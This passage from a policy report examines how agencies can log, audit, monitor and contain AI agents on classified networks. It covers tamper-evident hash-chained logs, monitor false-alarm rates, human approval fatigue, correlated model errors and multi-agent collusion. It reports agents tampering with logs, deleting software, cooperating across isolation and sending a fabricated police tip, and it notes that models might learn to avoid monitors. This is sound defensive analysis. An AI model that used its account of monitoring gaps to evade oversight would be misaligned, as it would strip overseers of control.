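Other causes would show up elsewhere in the record. If the major had wanted to leak the report, her request might show it. If a supplier had tampered with the model, other sessions on the same version might contain similar actions. If none of these causes explains the action, the agent probably chose it unprompted, but the investigator can reach that conclusion only by elimination.

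The record should include both the request and the authority because they can conflict. The major's delegation allowed the agent to move files, but her request gave it no reason to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, describes a similar case in which a purchasing agent is allowed to compare offers but not place an order.

Logs should also record refused actions. An agent that tried five locked folders before it found an open one has behaved differently from an agent that went straight to the right file, even if both finished with the same document. The model's written reasoning may also give an investigator a lead, but an executive of the security company Mitiga advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

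### Why ordinary logs fall short

A file server's log might record the same event only as user Tran moving R-220 to Common at 09:42:07. If the agent used Major Tran's login, the entry doesn't show which of them moved the file. An insider-threat officer might then investigate the major for something that a stranger's letter caused. The major could also blame the agent for something she did, and no one could disprove it from the log. Giving each agent its own identity, as described earlier, solves this part of the problem.

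Sub-agents cause another gap, because a server usually records only the program that contacted it. Suppose the major's agent starts a second agent, which calls a translation service, which fetches a file. The file server's log would show only the translation service. To connect the fetch to the major, every program in the chain has to pass on an identifier for the original request, and every log has to record it. If each system does this 95 per cent of the time, investigators could trace only 77 per cent of actions involving five handovers from end to end (0.95⁵).

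With conventional software, an investigator can often repeat the input and watch the fault recur. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same input may cause a fault in one session and not in the next. If the fault occurs in one run in 20 on average, an investigator who replays the session 20 times has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it. She would need 59 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. She also needs the original model, which the vendor may have since replaced.

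More than 400 people discussed such problems at a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they noted that monitoring networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. They wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what happens between the request and the action.

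Poor records can also lead to an overreaction. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident reached may suspend its whole system. On an operations floor, that could do more harm than the original fault.

### Monitoring rules written for people

The US government already requires agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks. After Chelsea Manning's disclosures, President Obama issued Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, which told agencies to set up insider-threat programmes. Minimum standards issued in November 2012 require this monitoring, and require agencies to have cleared employees sign a statement that they know about it.

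In Directive 504, the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these networks, requires agencies to be able to capture keystrokes, screen images and the full content of applications such as email and chat. Agencies must also be able to follow a file after somebody renames or moves it, and to attribute the data they collect to a specific user.

The rules for audit records come mainly from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. The catalogue does not bind classified systems by itself, because NIST describes its computing laboratory's remit as "other than national security-related information". The Committee on National Security Systems applies it to them through a separate instruction. An audit record must show the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. The basic control does not mention a model's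 instructions or the documents it read, but an agency may add such fields.

These rules are inconsistent about non-human users. The committee's glossary defines a user as an individual or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", which covers the major's agent. An agent that watches an intelligence feed overnight with nobody signed in fits that definition less clearly. The directive defines user activity monitoring as observing and recording the actions of an individual. The 2012 insider-threat policy defines an insider as a person with authorised access, which excludes agents, even though the Five Eyes agencies describe a compromised agent as an insider threat.

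The list of things to capture is also designed around a person working at a desk. Keystroke and screen monitoring would record the major typing her request and reading the summary, but it would miss the move in between because the agent's software calls the file server directly, without a keyboard or a screen. File tracking should catch the move but would not show why it happened. An agency could therefore meet every requirement on the list and still lack most of the fields in the sample record.

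Most organisations that advised NIST on agent security in early 2026 wanted additions to the existing rules, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft were among those that asked for agent-specific supplements to SP 800-53 and related guides. Such supplements would suit classified networks fairly well because the Committee on National Security Systems already draws on SP 800-53, but the committee would have to adopt them before they applied there. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering changes to its log management guide.

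### Protecting the log from the agent

A log is useless as evidence if the agent, its user or an intruder can rewrite it. METR and OpenAI give differing accounts of whether agents rewrote logs in the Hugging Face incident. The simplest protection is to send each record immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but has no command for changing old ones. People who run the agents should not administer that system.

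Cryptography can reveal changes that this separation fails to prevent. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different code. The logging system computes a code for each record from the record itself and the code before it:

codeₙ = H(recordₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

If somebody edits record 417 to remove the shared folder, the codes for that record and every later one no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the agency regularly copies the latest code, known as a checkpoint, to a place the intruder can't reach. On a classified network, the agency could print the checkpoint and keep it in a safe, or send it over a one-way link to a more highly classified network.

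*Can You Prove Your Log Wasn't Edited?*, by the newsletter writer arksher, quotes an open-source project that describes the goal as an audit trail that "the vendor runs but cannot edit". Arksher works on such tools and so has a stake in the idea, but it fits AI agents on government networks well, because vendors will probably run much of the software that produces the records.

Hash chains can't detect that a record was false when written or that the software never wrote one. An investigator can check for both problems by comparing logs from different systems. If the file server's log shows a file move at 09:42 and the agent platform's log doesn't, the platform's log is incomplete or wrong. The Mitiga executive recommends relying on the log of the system that receives a request, because the agent doesn't write that log.

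### A complete log is a secret collection

Storage costs are unlikely to stop an agency from keeping full records of every session. GenAI.mil handles 180,000 sessions a week, or roughly 25,000 a day. If each session involves 200 kilobytes of text, full records would take up about 5 gigabytes a day and 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one disk. Images and long coding sessions would add to this, but probably not enough to make storage too expensive.

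The contents of the logs are a much bigger problem. A log of everything that agents read holds extracts from every compartment they touched, so the lattice rule places it above all of them. It also holds the questions analysts asked. An enemy who saw this month's questions about a shipyard could work out which operation is coming, even without the answers. A central log would put all of this in date order and make the most valuable files on the network available to somebody who maintains computer systems, as Jack Teixeira did.

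An agency can reduce this risk by logging references to documents instead of their text. The sample record lists letter 114 by number, so a person who opens the log still has to request the letter from the file server. The log would also need the letter's hash, so that an investigator could tell whether somebody had altered the letter since. But the major's request and the summary she received exist nowhere else, so the log must keep their text, encrypted under a key that routine administrators don't hold.

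Need-to-know also limits who can review the records. On the hypothetical network of 2,000 staff in the previous section, only two people could receive output from a session that had read files in three compartments. One was the analyst who ran the session, so only one colleague could review it. If he works nights or is her friend, the review isn't worth much. An agency that wants independent review of its most restricted sessions has to admit reviewers to those compartments, which increases the number of people who know the secrets.

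### Twenty-five false alarms a day

Nobody can read 25,000 sessions a day, so software has to choose which ones people look at. Suppose that one session in 100,000 is harmful. The monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, which would be good performance. The share of alarms that are real is then:

P(harmful | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

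Here *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. On an average day, the monitor flags 0.24 of the 0.25 harmful sessions and raises 25 false alarms. Reviewers therefore see one real case about every four days, among more than a hundred false alarms.

| Assumptions | False alarms a day | One real alarm every | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
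| As above | 25 | 4 days | 1 in 106 |
| 1% of harmless sessions flagged | 250 | 4 days | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.01% of harmless sessions flagged | 2.5 | 4 days | 1 in 12 |
| One harmful session in a million | 25 | 42 days | 1 in 1,050 |

The detection rate hardly affects the last column. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent would change 1 in 106 to about 1 in 101, whereas cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would make an alarm about nine times as likely to be real. Stefan Axelsson made this point about ordinary intrusion detection in 1999.

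The one-in-100,000 rate is an assumption, since nobody has published a rate for government agents. The rate of breaches in Anthropic's evaluation runs was about four times as high, but many of those runs involved hacking exercises. The number of false alarms also depends on whether the monitor checks whole sessions or individual tool calls. If a session contains 20 tool calls and the monitor checks each one separately with the same error rate, the 25 false alarms become 500.

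At 20 minutes each, 25 alarms a day take just over eight hours, so one full-time reviewer could handle them, though staying alert would be harder. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Reading logs is a different task, but a reviewer may do no better if only 1 per cent of her alarms are real. If she missed 30 per cent of the real alarms, the agency would catch about 61 of the 91 harmful sessions in a year, instead of the 87 that the monitor flagged.

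A second monitor that examines only the flagged sessions can reduce false alarms. If it detects 90 per cent of the harmful ones among them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, the reviewer would get just over one false alarm a day, and about one alarm in seven would be real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. The same misleading sentence may cause both to err if they read the same transcript, so the second monitor should look at other evidence, such as the file server's log.

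Reviewers will also usually be too late to prevent harm. A session may last ten minutes, and participants at NIST's workshop warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can react. Software can suspend a flagged session immediately, but in the base case it would interrupt legitimate work 25 times a day. That seems tolerable across 25,000 sessions, unless one of the interrupted sessions belongs to a watch officer during an attack.

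### When a person has to approve

An agent can instead stop before a risky action and ask its user for approval. The user is already involved and knows what she wanted, so she might notice an action that has nothing to do with summarising letters. The safeguard fails if she approves without looking or can't judge the action she is shown.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers stop looking at what they approve. People approved 93 per cent of a coding agent's requests in the case mentioned earlier. In hospitals, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of computer warnings about drug safety. Neither figure proves carelessness, because most of the coding requests may have been fine and many of the warnings unnecessary. To find out, an organisation would have to insert requests it knows are bad and count how many of them reviewers approve.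 Airports run a similar test by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

For years, the Defense Department's cloud relied on approval by people who could not judge what they were approving. ProPublica reported in 2025 that "digital escorts" supervised Microsoft's engineers in China on systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are unclassified. An engineer described a job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the federal system. One contractor advertised the work from $18 an hour. The main requirement was a secret clearance, and technical skills were only preferred.

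The weakness here was that escorts didn't understand what they were looking at, rather than that they were fatigued. That contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Even 900 a month would be only 18 for each escort, or fewer than one per working day, so they had time to look. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

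NIST had long recommended in its guidelines that such escorts be technically qualified as well as cleared. In practice, their skill was harder to check than their clearance. The same could easily happen with the people who approve agents' actions, because a command can confirm an approver's clearance in a database, but not that she understands a 200-line change to a server.

Erickson saw some value in the arrangement because it ensured "a recording and a witness". One of the escorts expected that a malicious update would eventually be discovered, but didn't know whether it would do damage first. This kind of approval helps with attribution and deterrence but prevents little. An agent can't be deterred, so the approval would lose that benefit if an agent were doing the work.

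Approval works better when requests are rare, specific and about things the approver understands. The major can judge little from "Allow file operation?", but she would probably stop if asked "Move R-220, compartment A, to a folder that 640 people can open?" Software should write that question from the actual tool call and the folder's access list, because a model misled by a hostile letter might describe the move as tidying up. Systems that track labels, such as FIDES, can also reduce the number of questions.

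### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued joint guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super Intelligence" is the government's new term for AI. The document gives ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices cover five stages.

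| Stage | Practice | Examples of what it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Least privilege, single-use machines, a short list of permitted network connections |
| Prepare | 2. Ready the organisation | Drills, severity scores, outside auditors, a risk assessment before work starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | A defined scope for each agent; decoys that reveal an agent outside it |
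| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Staged attacks on monitors; no agent access to logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect and analyse evidence | Time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs; copies of the model and its environment |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Automatic shutdown, new credentials, removal of backdoors |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Rebuilding from trusted copies; replaying the incident against the new controls |
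| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Timelines and transcripts for the owners of affected systems |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Legally required reports, then voluntary details of incidents and near misses |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Publication where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Several details cover problems that conventional incident plans don't. The agencies tell operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also warn that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it, which matters if the monitor is a language model. Investigators should have people verify the key facts and should cross-check findings with models from a different family. Investigators on a classified network with only one vendor's models could not do this cross-check.

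Under the seventh practice, the operator tests a new control by replaying the recorded actions and checking whether the control would have stopped them. This works even if the model would not choose the same actions again. The agencies add that the fix for an incident during training must not make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, penalising a model only when a monitor catches it might teach the model to avoid the monitor.

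The practices apply to what the agencies call SI control incidents. In these incidents, agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on their task. A near miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so actions caused by prompt injection don't count.

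This definition depends on attribution, which nobody has done yet when the alarm sounds. Moving report R-220 is a cyberattack if the agent was following instructions in a letter, and a control incident if it acted of its own accord. The file server's log is the same in both cases, and only the record of what the agent read can distinguish them. An agency would therefore do better to collect the same evidence every time and classify the event later.

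The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the intended readers as organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The practices can also apply to organisations that deploy agents. A military office that tests an agent before authorising it is an evaluator, so many of the practices fit its work. They fit less well for a supply office that uses a finished agent from a vendor, because that office may have no copy of the model to preserve and no access to the model's reasoning unless the contract provides them.

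The Mitiga executive mainly criticises the document for addressing the laboratories that train and test agents rather than the outside organisations that those agents have harmed. The executive also objects that the third practice covers monitoring of the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but not identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The document does tell operators to revoke credentials after an incident, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that it refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. Still, the objection about identity is fair for classified networks, where the agent's account is often the only information about the agent available to a file server.

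### Deadlines that start at discovery

The ten practices set no deadline of their own for reporting. Existing rules do, but they depend on who runs the affected system.

| Who must report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | Cyber incidents affecting systems with controlled defence information | 72 hours after discovery |
| Cleared contractors | Cyber incidents on their classified systems | Immediately |
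| Federal agencies | Major incidents, to Congress | 7 days after concluding that one occurred |
| Large AI suppliers to the Pentagon | Security incidents, under a Senate bill | 72 hours, if the bill passes |

These rules may not all cover an agent's own misconduct. The contractor rule defines a cyber incident by its actual or potential effect on a system or its information, so it would probably cover an agent that sent files to an outside website. It might not cover an agent that gave a commander a false summary, since no system was compromised. NIST is considering separate guidance for incidents like this, in which AI malfunctions or acts in an unintended way without a security breach.

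The deadlines also start only when somebody notices the incident. According to the Mitiga executive, Anthropic said that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. Under a 72-hour rule, the report on the Philadelphia tip would have been due by day 75. Reviews of old transcripts uncovered both Anthropic's earlier breaches and the Medicare breach, so requiring a weekly review of a sample of sessions could shorten the delay more than a stricter deadline would. Agencies would also have to keep the records long enough for someone to find the problem.

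## What changes when there are hundreds of thousands of agents

Having "many agents" can mean that an organisation's staff have defined many, that many are running at once, or that many are passing work to one another. The Pentagon's public totals count agents that staff have defined. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, puts the total on GenAI.mil at more than half a million. According to Google, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had expected users to build a handful, but they built over 40,000 in the first week. All of these agents are on an unclassified platform. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that Stanley wants to take the platform to higher classification levels, so the problems of scale could arise there too.

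| Kind of scale | What to count | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Many defined | Saved configurations | Duplicates, missing owners, old permissions, agents nobody has retested |
| Many running | Sessions per day, and sessions open at once | A daily toll of rare errors, overload, one fault that affects thousands of sessions |
| Many interacting | Links between agents | Errors passed along, false agreement, permissions that combine |

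An agency can have one of these without the others. One popular agent may be open in 5,000 sessions at once, and five agents in a chain can mislead each other on a network that has no other agents. Interaction grows fastest, because *n* agents can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 agents and about 50 million for 10,000.

### Small error rates add up

An agent that completes each step of a task with probability *q* completes all *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ, if the steps are independent and any failure ruins the task.

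| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Real agents do better than this when they correct their mistakes. If an agent is 99 per cent reliable per step, and a check after each step lets it correct nine errors in ten, its reliability rises to 99.9 per cent per step and it completes 95 per cent of 50-step tasks instead of 60 per cent. An agency can add such checks even if it can't improve its vendor's model.

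Most failed tasks do little harm because the user can see the failure, such as an unfinished report. A serious error might be overwriting another command's stock records or sending a restricted file to the wrong office. Suppose one run in 10,000 causes a serious error. An officer who uses an agent twice a day, 250 days a year, would expect one in 20 years, so she would reasonably trust it. A fleet with 300,000 runs a day would have 30 serious errors every day, or about 11,000 a year.

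The figure of 300,000 runs a day and the rate of serious errors are both assumptions. GenAI.mil's April traffic was about a twelfth of that figure, which would mean two or three serious errors a day at the same rate. A better model may not reduce the total, because staff tend to use a tool more as it improves, and doubling use would cancel out halving the error rate.

### When many runs fail for the same reason

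The average of 30 errors a day doesn't tell an agency how bad its worst days will be. That depends on whether the errors are related. For *N* runs, each with a probability *p* of a serious error, the variance of the daily total is:

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Here *r* is the correlation between any two runs. If errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 5. Nearly every day then has between 15 and 45 errors, so an office can plan staffing around that. If *r* is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 95.

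A correlation of 0.001 would be almost impossible to detect by comparing two runs, but it has a large effect because each run is correlated with 299,999 others, which makes the term in brackets about 301. These figures would fit, for example, 99 days with about 20 errors each followed by a day with about 970, which still averages 30 a day. If each error takes a person an hour to repair, the agency needs three people on an ordinary day and about 120 on the bad one.

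Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many components fail at once from one shared cause. A fleet of agents can fail this way from at least four causes.

| Shared cause | How one fault spreads | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Agents built on it make the same mistake when they meet similar material | Using several models; testing on the agency's own tasks |
| Update | A new version changes every agent overnight | Releasing it to a few sessions first; keeping the old version ready |
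| Poisoned document | Any agent that searches the shared index may retrieve it | Recording which answers drew on which documents |
| Identity service | An outage stops every agent, or a flaw gives them all too much access | A tested backup; servers that refuse access when in doubt |

A gradual release is probably the cheapest of these protections. On the bad day in the example, the error rate rises to about one in 300. If an update had caused this and the agency had given it to only 1 per cent of sessions, there would have been about ten serious errors in 3,000 runs, where staff would normally expect none. They could then have withdrawn the update before it caused the other 960. This works for errors that people notice within a day, such as deleted files. It is much less effective against an update that makes summaries slightly less accurate.

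One agent can also make many others fail at once. Breaking Defense repeats a Financial Times account of Kiro, an agent at Amazon Web Services, which purportedly decided that the best way to upgrade a piece of software was to delete it and start again. It needed no human permission to do so, and it caused a 13-hour outage. On a secret network, an agent that did this to the main document server would stop every other agent that reads from it.

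When many errors share a cause, a single repair may stop them all. Removing one poisoned document is easier than finding 970 unrelated bugs, though staff still have to undo the 970 errors.

### Different models make similar mistakes

DefenseScoop reported that GenAI.mil has offered models from three companies since August. If the 300,000 runs were split equally among three models with unrelated faults, and *r* were still 0.001 within each group, the standard deviation would fall from 95 to 55. A problem with one model would affect a third as many runs.

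Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Models were more likely to share mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Agencies want accurate models, so the ones they buy are likely to be among those that share the most mistakes.

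*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement in a specialised field. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

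Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. If all forecasters make errors of about the same size, the variance formula also gives the number of independent opinions that *N* correlated ones are worth:

effective number = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

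Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. An intelligence office that asked all three models whether a ship would sail would therefore learn little more than it would from asking one.

Some pairs of models are more independent than others, and Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to find them. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and ran the answers through file-compression software, two models at a time. If two sets of answers compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. After adjusting for which characters the answers contained, they compared these results with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance, correlated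 failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 48 per cent lower, at 0.086, for the most different. When they compared the meaning of the answers instead, the two figures were almost the same (0.141 and 0.139), so choosing models whose answers seem different is not enough.

These studies tested models without tools, mostly on questions with one right answer, so their results don't give the *r* for a working fleet. Two sessions about unrelated subjects probably have less in common than two models answering the same exam question. But the studies weaken the assumption that a second vendor's model provides an independent check. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A grader that shares another model's misconception marks that model's wrong answer as correct.

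According to Edwards, the Pentagon is piloting agents that automate part of the paperwork for an authorization to operate, the official approval to run a system. If an agent checks the security documents of other agents built on the same model, it is likely to miss the same omissions they did. The checking agent should use a model chosen because it makes different errors, and a person should check a sample of its approvals against the system itself.

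### What goes wrong when agents work together

Research on interacting agents usually starts from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which investigates why groups of agents often did little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks. People closely examined 150 records of such groups at work and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Their agreement score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The paper's final version applies these categories to more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks.

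The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 44.2 per cent of failures to poor system design, 32.3 per cent to misunderstandings between agents and 23.5 per cent to weak checking of results. Agents that ignored explicit task instructions account for 11.8 per cent of failures, and agents that approved faulty work for 9.1 per cent. In the paper's design, ordinary software decides when a task is finished and checks the result, while the model only reasons about causes. This addresses the design and checking failures, which make up about two-thirds of the total. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better models alone would not be enough.

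Errors spread because one agent's output is another's input. Suppose an agent reads a survey of a bridge and records its load limit as 70 tonnes instead of 40. A second agent routes a convoy over the bridge, and a third assigns 60-tonne tanks to the convoy. The second and third agents handled their inputs correctly, so a reviewer who compares each agent's output with its input will find a fault only at the first step. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that accidents can arise between components that all work as designed, and that checking each one can't replace a check of the whole system. Here, someone would have to compare the final convoy plan with the original survey.

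Adding agents to criticise one another doesn't always help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three case studies of agents estimating probabilities. In one, criticism from the other agents eliminated a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any evidence. Three cases can't show how common these problems are, but intelligence agencies know both from human committees. An agency could at least require agents to record their answers before seeing each other's, so that any dissent is preserved.

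*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies how errors spread among agents and how groups recover from them or settle on a wrong answer. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often the same warning signs appear in discussions that reach the right one. A monitor built on those signs would also need to be tested on successful discussions, or it might raise too many false alarms.

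Redundancy is another proposed remedy. *The Six Sigma Agent* suggests giving the same step to several agents and accepting the answer they agree on. If each of five agents is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time. Errors are not independent when five copies of one model read the same misleading letter, and the Colombian test suggests that they may not be independent even across 15 different models. Voting therefore helps most with random slips, such as a miscopied date, and least with deception or misconceptions from training.

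### Collusion and overload

Agents can combine their abilities in harmful ways without intending to. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated cooperated through a shared package store. Parisel, whose map of influence between agents was described in an earlier section, adds a test for what he calls collusion. The test checks whether connected agents could combine authorizations, manipulate a decision, or join abilities from separate parts of the organisation. For example, one agent might be able to request access to a raid folder while another can approve requests.

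Checking every possible group of agents is impractical, since even 30 agents form more than a billion groups. Parisel's test only has to check the 870 ordered pairs among those 30, because every dangerous combination it looks for can be found by checking pairs. With 10,000 connected agents there are about 100 million ordered pairs, which a computer can check but people can't investigate one by one. The approach is theoretical, with no results yet from a real fleet. It also needs a complete list of what each agent can read and write, which a large organisation may not have.

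There is less evidence about overload. *The Six Sigma Agent* lists unpredictable behaviour under heavy load among the known weaknesses of agent systems, but there are no published measurements from a government fleet. If 300,000 runs a day each make 20 tool calls within an eight-hour working day, the network's servers receive about 208 calls a second. As in other software, retries can make an overload worse. If one server slows down and every agent that gets no answer tries three more times, demand on that server could quadruple while it is already slow. Agents may also look for other ways to get the data.

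An administrator can limit the number of calls per session, make agents wait longer after each failure, and reserve some capacity for urgent work. Without such a reserve, a watch officer's question during an attack would wait in the same queue as thousands of requests for award citations.

### Keeping track of agents after people have built them

Executive Gov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* describes agents that staff can build without knowing how to program, with award submissions and lists of action items as typical jobs. Staff can produce useful tools quickly this way, but many of them have never had to decide who may see a file that an agent uses, or whether the agent needs to change records or only read them. If 1 per cent of half a million agents are set up badly, that is 5,000 agents.

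Builders also leave, since US service members usually change posts every few years. If builders move every three years on average and leave their agents behind, about 167,000 of the half million agents will lose their owners each year, or more than 450 a day. An agent may then keep access to a folder for an exercise that ended long ago. No one asks its former owner about it anymore, and her successor may not know it exists.

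Duplicate agents make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose 400 units copy the same agent for writing after-action reports, and someone later finds that its instructions cause it to leave out near misses. Somebody has to find and correct all 400 copies, some of which will have new names. Replacing them with one maintained version makes the repair easy, but a future mistake in that version would affect all 400 units, so it needs more careful review than any of the copies did.

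The basic tool for managing this many agents is an inventory. It should record each agent's owner and a deputy, its purpose, model version, instructions, files, tools and permitted users, and the dates of its last use, last test and expiry. The platform can fill in most of these fields automatically. An agent that nobody has used for 90 days could lose its access unless its owner renews it. The platform should archive the agent's definition instead of deleting it, because investigators may need to know what the agent did.

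Benkovich and Valkov keep each agent's definition in a version-controlled text file, as programmers do with code. A colleague reviews each change before it takes effect, and an administrator can restore the previous version. Common parts, such as the set-up for a database connection, can be kept in a shared module, so a correction made there applies to every agent that uses it.

At 15 minutes each, reviewing half a million agent definitions this way would take 125,000 hours, or about 70 people working for a year. An agency could reserve full review for agents that can send messages, change records, run without a user, or serve people outside the builder's office. If these make up 2 per cent of the total, reviewing them would take 2,500 hours. Agents that only draft text from files their user already has could run within fixed limits without individual review.

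A new model version creates the same difficulty for testing. Unedited instructions that worked with the old version may produce different behaviour with the new one. Running twenty tests for each of half a million agents would take 10 million runs, more than GenAI.mil would handle in a year at its April rate, and would still miss rare errors. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent's serious error rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a serious error. An agency can run that many tests for a few widely used designs but not for each officer's own agent, so it has to limit what untested agents can do.

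### Switching agents off everywhere

When staff discover that a model version or a tool is unsafe, the damage depends partly on how quickly they can revoke credentials. In an eight-hour day, 300,000 runs average 625 new sessions a minute. If revocation takes an hour to reach every server, another 37,500 sessions may start with the fault, compared with about 3,100 if it takes five minutes.

One way an administrator can stop the whole fleet is to issue credentials that expire after five minutes and then refuse to renew them. With ten-minute sessions, around 6,250 sessions would be open at once, and renewing their credentials would take only about 21 requests a second. The drawback is greater dependence on the identity service. If it fails, every agent on the network stops within five minutes.

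Administrators should also be able to stop one session, every session of one agent, all agents with a certain tool, or everything on one model version. An agency that can only stop everything will hesitate to do so, because commanders may depend on agents unaffected by the fault. The inventory makes the narrower choices possible, and a regular drill would show whether they work. The drill should include servers that keep their own copy of an old permission and tasks already waiting in a queue.

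An official inventory doesn't cover agents that people connect without permission. IBTimes UK says a contractor's Claude Code agent on NIPRNet could create cloud servers, though the account is contested. If the report is right, disabling the contractor's login would not necessarily have shut down servers the agent had already created. Administrators would have to trace those separately, along with any new accounts and keys on them.

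### Removing Claude took longer than replacing it

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best public example of replacing a model on classified networks. In March 2026 the department gave itself six months to remove Claude from them. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude there, told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple. The change was difficult because staff had to disconnect each integration separately and a replacement needed security approval before it could run. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on these networks "takes months and months and months."

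Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that recertifying replacements could take 12 to 18 months, according to the website Circlo. An official said in a story carried by the radio station WDEZ that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, which many had used to write software. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

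It is unclear when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said in September that Maven no longer used it. In October a spokesperson confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and had still been used the week before for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. Michael later left room for uses outside war. When a CNBC interviewer asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

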